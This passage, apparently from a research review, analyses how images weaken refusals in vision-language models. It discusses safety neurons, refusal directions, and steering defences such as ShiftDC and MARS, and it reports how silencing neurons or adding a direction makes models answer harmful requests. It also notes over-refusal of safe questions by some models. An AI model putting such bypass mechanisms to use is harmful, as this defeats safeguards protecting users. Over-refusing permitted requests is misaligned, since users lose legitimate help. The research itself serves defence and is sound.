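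When the question itself was harmful, the models refused 92.6% of the time on average with no image and 90.9% with a harmful one. The input effect was less than 2 points, compared with about 60 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe.

Three models depart from this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9% with a harmful image but was 90.9% with an ordinary photograph, so the content of the image mattered. In about half of the cases where the harmful image turned a refusal into an answer, the model mentioned the image before complying. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's refusal rate fell by 11.4 points with a harmful image and by 7.4 points with a blank one. Qwen3-VL-2B's rose from 85.6% with no image to 99.3% with an ordinary photograph.

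The researchers kept only the 472 of 992 requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This selection should, if anything, exaggerate the drop in refusals when models are shown an image. But it also removes borderline requests, where an image might make the most difference, so the small average effect applies only to requests that most models clearly treat as harmful.

Refusal rates varied much more when only the picture was harmful, ranging from 10.4% to 93.4% with the neutral question. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* found a similar weakness using pictures from HADES. Replacing the harmful question with a neutral one while keeping the picture reduced refusals from 94.7% to 62.0% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 89.4% to 17.2% in Molmo2, another open model.

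Some refusals had little to do with harm. Gemma-4-31B refused 17.4% of safe questions paired with an unrelated harmful image, 19.2% with an ordinary photograph, and 1.8% with no image. Perhaps it refused because the question didn't fit the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B refused safe questions more often when the image was harmful (24.8%) than when it was ordinary (8.8%).

### What this means for the two accounts

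If image vectors always kept a backbone from refusing, all ten models should have refused far less often with a blank image. They didn't, probably because developers now include images in safety training, which makes such inputs familiar. If so, the out-of-distribution account may be right about LLaVA but describe a problem that developers have largely fixed, at least for requests that state the harm in words.

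The weight-forgetting account has a similar difficulty. Alibaba updated all of Qwen3-VL's weights during multimodal training on about two trillion tokens, yet the 8B and 32B versions still refuse at least 97% of the harmful text questions. Either that training erased little, or later safety training restored what it had erased. Li and colleagues didn't test the original backbones, so their results don't show which happened.

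Text safety training couldn't include harm that appears only in a picture, so the out-of-distribution account predicts weaker refusals there. The printed requests complicate this explanation because they also reach the backbone as image vectors, yet the models refused 87.5% of them on average, compared with 65.3% of the harmful scenes. Image vectors can evidently trigger refusals, especially when the image contains words the model can read.

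A low refusal rate for harmful scenes also doesn't necessarily mean that a model lost any safety. Text-only models did poorly on VLSBench too, so perhaps many backbones never handled such cases well. Some of the scenes are hard to recognise, or lead to harmless answers.

### Models trained on images from the start

A natively multimodal model learns from images and text together during its main training, instead of starting as a finished text model. If its developers teach it to refuse only after that, the earlier image training can't have overwritten its refusals, so any remaining weakness with images must have another cause.

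Li and colleagues classify four of their ten models as natively multimodal: Gemma-4-31B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B. A model with that label may still have been built from a text model. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports that developers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University built GLM-4.1V-Thinking by connecting the text model GLM-4-9B-0414 to an image encoder through a small network. They then trained it for 120,000 steps on batches of 1,536 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 1.5 trillion tokens in total. If the text model had already learned to refuse, that much training could have weakened its refusals. GLM's poor results therefore aren't evidence against the weight-forgetting account.

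Gemma-4-31B is a better test. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes initial training on a mixture that included web documents, code and images, with a frozen image encoder. Google DeepMind filtered unsafe material out of this data and used later training to improve the model's compliance with the company's safety policies. The finished model refused 94.5% of the harmful questions as text and at least 98.2% with each of the seven kinds of image.

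With the neutral question, though, Gemma-4-31B refused 99.5% of printed requests and 89.1% of harmful scenes. This gap is small, and overwriting by multimodal training can't explain it. One clear case isn't enough to separate the benefit of native training from that of Google's safety data.

The ordinary version of Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of harmful scenes paired with the neutral question, while the thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers, refused only 50.8%. The two versions refused harmful questions without an image at almost the same rate. The reasoning may lead the model to treat the neutral question as a request for description, but native training alone could not explain a difference this large.

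### Neurons that produce refusals

A model that answers a harmful request may have lost the ability to refuse, or it may have failed to use it. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two, so Li and colleagues looked for the neurons in each model that produce refusals. A neuron in their study is one of the numbers that a layer computes, and they could test roughly a million in each model.

They began by comparing activations on harmful requests that the model refused with activations on safe requests that it answered. This left about 2,000 candidate neurons per model. They tested up to 500 of the strongest candidates by replacing each neuron's value with its average value on safe requests and measuring the change in

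P(q) = Σ_{t ∈ K} p(t | q)

Here q is a harmful request, K is the set of tokens that typically begin a refusal, and p(t | q) is the probability that the reply starts with token t. If P falls when a neuron takes its safe value, that neuron was helping to produce the refusal. The researchers averaged the fall over 250 harmful requests and compared it with the effect of changing 300 control neurons:

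Z = (average fall for the neuron − average fall for the controls) / standard deviation for the controls

The researchers kept neurons whose effect was too large to be likely by chance. They then fixed these neurons at their safe values and repeated the search twice, because other neurons can take over when the first ones stop working.

The search found between 48 and 130 text-safety neurons per model, with an average of 88, or less than 0.01% of the total. Fixing them all at their safe values lowered refusals of harmful questions by an average of 43 points across the eight image conditions, with drops ranging from 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. In the seven models tested for general knowledge, exam scores changed by no more than 0.3 points.

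Refusals of harmful pictures also depend partly on the text-safety neurons. Silencing them lowered refusals by an average of about 20 points when a harmful scene was paired with the neutral question. The mechanism is therefore present in current models and can respond to images, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that multimodal training erased it. However, the study included only finished models, so these neurons may have contributed even more to refusals in the original backbones.

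Some of the effect is on how models word their refusals rather than on whether they refuse. On a separate set of harmful requests, silencing Gemma's neurons reduced stock refusal phrases by 23.5 points, but refusals as judged by GPT-4o fell by only 2.0. The model mostly still refused, using different wording. The two measures fell by similar amounts only in Qwen3-VL-2B, by 22.5 and 21.0 points. The other eight models fell between these two cases.

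The same search with harmful pictures found far fewer neurons, from zero to nine per model. Silencing them lowered refusals on similar pictures by up to 40 points, but had little consistent effect on pictures from other sources. GLM had no visual safety neurons, which means little because it refused only 5.7% of those pictures. Gemma also had none, even though it refused more than 90% of them by the phrase count.

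Li and colleagues conclude that text safety is concentrated and visual safety is diffuse. As further evidence, they removed whole directions from the activations, the ones that best separated harmful from harmless inputs. They report that text safety needs about five directions and visual safety at least 50. The image results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B support this conclusion less than they seem to. The figures are changes in refusal rate, in percentage points.

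| Directions removed | Best separating directions | Random directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 50 | −53 | −25 | −28 |

Removing random directions also lowers refusals, and removing more of them lowers refusals further. After subtracting that effect, a single direction accounts for almost as much of the drop as 50 do. On text, removing five directions lowered refusals by only 5 points, so those directions evidently miss most of what produces text refusals. The neuron search is good evidence that few individual neurons specialise in visual harm, but visual safety could still depend on a single direction spread across many neurons.

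### Activations that look safer

Three studies of such directions offer different explanations of what an image does to a request. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that it makes the request look safer to the model. They compared requests paired with images to the same requests paired with written captions, mainly in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4. In the harmful cases, much of the danger was in the image, as when someone asks how to make "this product" next to an image of a bomb.

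The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe requests using the model's activations at the last input position. It was about 90% accurate with captions but about 65% accurate with pictures. A classifier trained on captions and then applied to pictures labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe.

To measure this shift in each layer, they calculated

s = average activation for safe text − average activation for harmful text

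m = h(request, picture) − h(request, caption)

The vector s points from harmful to safe, and m is the change in activations when a picture replaces a caption. The cosine similarity between average m and s was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Even blank images moved activations in the safe direction.

MiniGPT-4's poor separation of safe and unsafe pictures can't come from overwritten weights, because its backbone is frozen. This supports the out-of-distribution account, although the projector could have learned to produce the shift. The comparison between answered and refused requests is weaker evidence, because sorting requests by outcome almost guarantees that their activations will differ in some way related to refusing.

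Zou and colleagues then removed the part of the shift that lay along s:

h′ = h − [(m · s) / ‖s‖²] s

Their method, ShiftDC, resembles Liu and colleagues' earlier correction but leaves the rest of the image's effect in place. On MM-SafetyBench images that showed the harmful content as text, ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 69.3% to 39.7%, and it barely changed the model's scores on general image tests.

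### Harm recognised but not refused

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, object that moving the danger from the words to the picture also changes the wording, so either change could explain why the model answers. Some kinds of harm, such as fraud, are also hard to recognise in a picture. The researchers therefore kept the harmful words and added an image, testing mainly LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

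With these inputs, the model's activations formed three groups: harmless requests, refused requests and harmful requests that the model answered. A simple classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. The researchers conclude that the model detects the harm but enters a state in which detecting it doesn't lead to a refusal.

The three groups are weaker evidence than they seem. The harmless and harmful requests came from different collections, so a classifier could separate them by style. The activations at the last position also determine the first word of the reply, so they should differ depending on whether the model is about to refuse or answer.

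Wei and colleagues also found that many harmful answers contained warnings, such as a reminder that hacking is illegal. Such a warning is good evidence that the model recognized the request as harmful, but their count probably includes false positives because they searched for phrases such as "it is essential to". One of their examples uses those words to advise a hacker to cover his tracks.

Their measure of the image's effect uses the direction from refused to answered requests:

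d = (μ_answered − μ_refused) / ‖μ_answered − μ_refused‖

shift = [h(request, image) − h(request alone)] · d

μ_answered and μ_refused are average activations for harmful requests with images. Harmful requests that the model answered had larger shifts than those it refused, while harmless requests had shifts near zero. The shift was also larger when the picture was closer in meaning to the request. Subtracting the shift whenever it exceeded a fifth of the image's total effect lowered LLaVA's unsafe rate on HADES with generated pictures from 77.3% to 12.2%, while its ScienceQA score stayed at 64.0.

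In the same test, ShiftDC lowered the rate only to 67.2%. It did better on MM-SafetyBench, lowering the rate from 80.6% to 44.3%, perhaps because the harmful examples used to define its direction came from there. Wei and colleagues took their direction from HADES, but it worked about equally well on both tests.

### Harmless images along the refusal direction

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* seems to contradict the claim that images make requests look safer. The researchers computed a refusal direction from text alone:

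r = average activation for refused requests − average activation for accepted requests

In Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, they then measured how well r separated harmful pictures from harmless ones:

Separation = average cos(h_harmful, r) − average cos(h_harmless, r)

The score was close to zero. The problem was worst in Gemma 3, where the activations for harmful and harmless images both lay strongly in the direction of refusal. The researchers attribute this to a component that all images share, which they estimated by averaging the activations for randomly coloured squares. Subtracting that average from every image's activation moved harmful images towards the refused text and harmless ones towards the accepted text.

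The activations therefore contained the information needed to tell harmful pictures from harmless ones, but a much larger effect, common to all images, hid it. Their steering method, MARS, subtracts this common effect before determining whether to push the model towards refusal. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe pictures, MARS raised its refusal rate from 14.2% to 78.5% for harmful pictures and from 0.1% to 2.2% for harmless ones.

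### Can the three findings be reconciled?

Studies may disagree about which way images push activations because they use different points of comparison. Zou and colleagues compare a picture with its caption, whereas a picture's raw alignment with r is measured without one. Suppose that, along r, harmful text sits at 10, harmless text at 2, a harmful picture at 5, a harmless picture at 4 and a coloured square at 4.5. Both pictures point towards refusal because their values are positive, but both also fall on the safe side of 6, the midpoint between the two kinds of text. Subtracting the coloured square's 4.5 moves the harmful picture to 0.5 and the harmless one to −0.5, on opposite sides of zero.

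These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have made both measurements in the same model. The newer models may respond to images differently from LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. But raw alignment with r can't be what makes a model refuse, since Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of the harmless pictures that aligned so strongly with r.

The disagreement over whether the model recognises harm probably comes mainly from differences in the inputs. Zou and colleagues put the harmful content mostly in the image, where a model can miss it, while Wei and colleagues left it in the text. Both could be right about their own cases. Earlier work on text models, cited in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, also found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. An image could therefore make a model less likely to refuse even when it still recognises the harm, or it could keep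 the model from recognising a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse.

If so, the out-of-distribution account covers at least two failures. The backbone may fail to detect the danger in a picture, or it may detect the danger but not refuse. Both would leave the ability to refuse intact, but the natural remedy for the first would be examples of dangerous scenes, and for the second, examples of harmful text paired with pictures.

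### Steering can produce refusals whatever the cause

Liu and colleagues' correction might have worked simply by pushing LLaVA towards refusal, and the newer methods might work the same way. A strong enough push will make most models refuse, even if overwritten weights caused the loss of safety or the model never had much safety training.

LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, refused only 33% of the harmful text prompts used to find its refusal direction, yet MARS raised its refusals on HADES by 32.1 points. The added refusals can't all be a return to the model's normal behaviour on text, because that behaviour was already unsafe.

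ShiftDC's results raise a similar doubt. The method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on printed requests to 39.7%, below the 49.2% Zou and colleagues measured for text. A correction that only undid the picture's effect shouldn't make the model safer than it is on text, unless the captions ShiftDC relies on made the danger more explicit. Wei and colleagues define their direction by the difference between answering and refusing, so moving activations back along it should produce refusals almost regardless of why the model had answered.

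In the reverse test, adding the direction made LLaVA give harmful answers to between 67.7% and 80.1% of the harmful requests it had refused. This is strong evidence that the direction affects whether LLaVA refuses, but any model that sometimes refuses would have such a direction. The result doesn't show that ordinary images cause the failures through this direction.

Tests on harmless inputs can show whether steering does more than make a model cautious. When MARS did not subtract the shared image component, it made Molmo2 refuse 99.2% of harmless pictures. With the subtraction, d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless inputs, rose from about 2.0 to 2.8 in Qwen3-VL-8B. In Gemma 3 it went from 2.2 to 2.1, so steering had mainly made that model more likely to refuse. The improvement in Qwen3-VL shows that useful information was available to the model, but doesn't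 explain how the model came to ignore it.

### Where a visible hazard gets lost

More specific interventions can locate a failure instead of just overriding it. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built pairs of inputs, one safe and one dangerous, that differ in one small detail. In 57 pairs, only one word of the request changes, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. In another 60, only one region of the image changes, such as a traffic light that turns red.

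The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B whether each combination was safe. The models judged 78 of the dangerous images to be safe. In 61 of those cases, they correctly answered a separate question about the dangerous detail, such as whether the traffic light was red, so most of the mistakes weren't due to an inability to recognize the detail. But that question told the models what to look for, so a correct answer doesn't show that they would have noticed the detail unprompted.

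To find where the verdict forms, they ran the dangerous input but copied in activations from the safe one, a few positions and one layer at a time. They measured how much of the safe verdict came back:

Recovery = (P_patched − P_dangerous) / (P_safe − P_dangerous)

Each P is the probability that the model labels the input safe. A recovery of 0 means the copied activations changed nothing, and 1 means they fully restored the safe verdict.

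The verdict was located at the changed word or image region in early layers, in the text after it in the middle layers, and at the last input position in later layers. It moved to the last position at about layer 45 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, layer 19 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. For changed words and changed images, this move happened within one layer of each other.

Around that layer, nearly the same direction determined the verdict for text pairs and image pairs. The directions estimated from each had a cosine similarity of 0.92, and each could change verdicts on the other kind of pair. Removing the direction left at most 28% of the difference between safe and dangerous verdicts. These models therefore don't need a separate safety mechanism for images. This also fits the results from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where, after subtracting the effect of random directions, removing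 one visual direction lowered refusals almost as much as removing 50.

When a model missed a hazard that it could identify, its activations for the dangerous part of the image had changed as much as in successful cases, but its activations for the text after the image had shifted only 9% to 20% as far. When the researchers asked about the detail directly, the activations for the same text shifted 75% to 85% as far. The model could evidently read the image vectors, but little of the relevant information reached the text when the question was about safety in general.

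This is a narrower failure than the out-of-distribution account usually describes. An image in the input didn't by itself seem to impair the models' judgement. On the pairs with one changed word, they judged 110 of 171 correctly with the image and 104 with a caption in its place. They made many mistakes in both cases, so part of the problem is a general difficulty judging requests in context.

The researchers then strengthened the attention that the later text paid to the image positions most likely to signal danger. This recovered 32 of the 59 hazards tested. None of the four comparison methods, which included steering the verdict towards danger, recovered more than 18. Strengthening attention to the same positions in later layers recovered only one. The repair also raised the number of pairs for which the model judged both versions correctly from 66 to 93 of 180, so it did more than make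 every input look dangerous.

All of these results concern yes-or-no verdicts the models gave when asked about safety. A model can recognise danger when asked about it and still help with a dangerous request. In a small check on ordinary answers, pushing activations towards danger raised the share containing a warning from 42–53% to 60–82%, depending on the model. The same direction therefore affects what the models tell users, but the researchers have not yet traced its role in an outright refusal.
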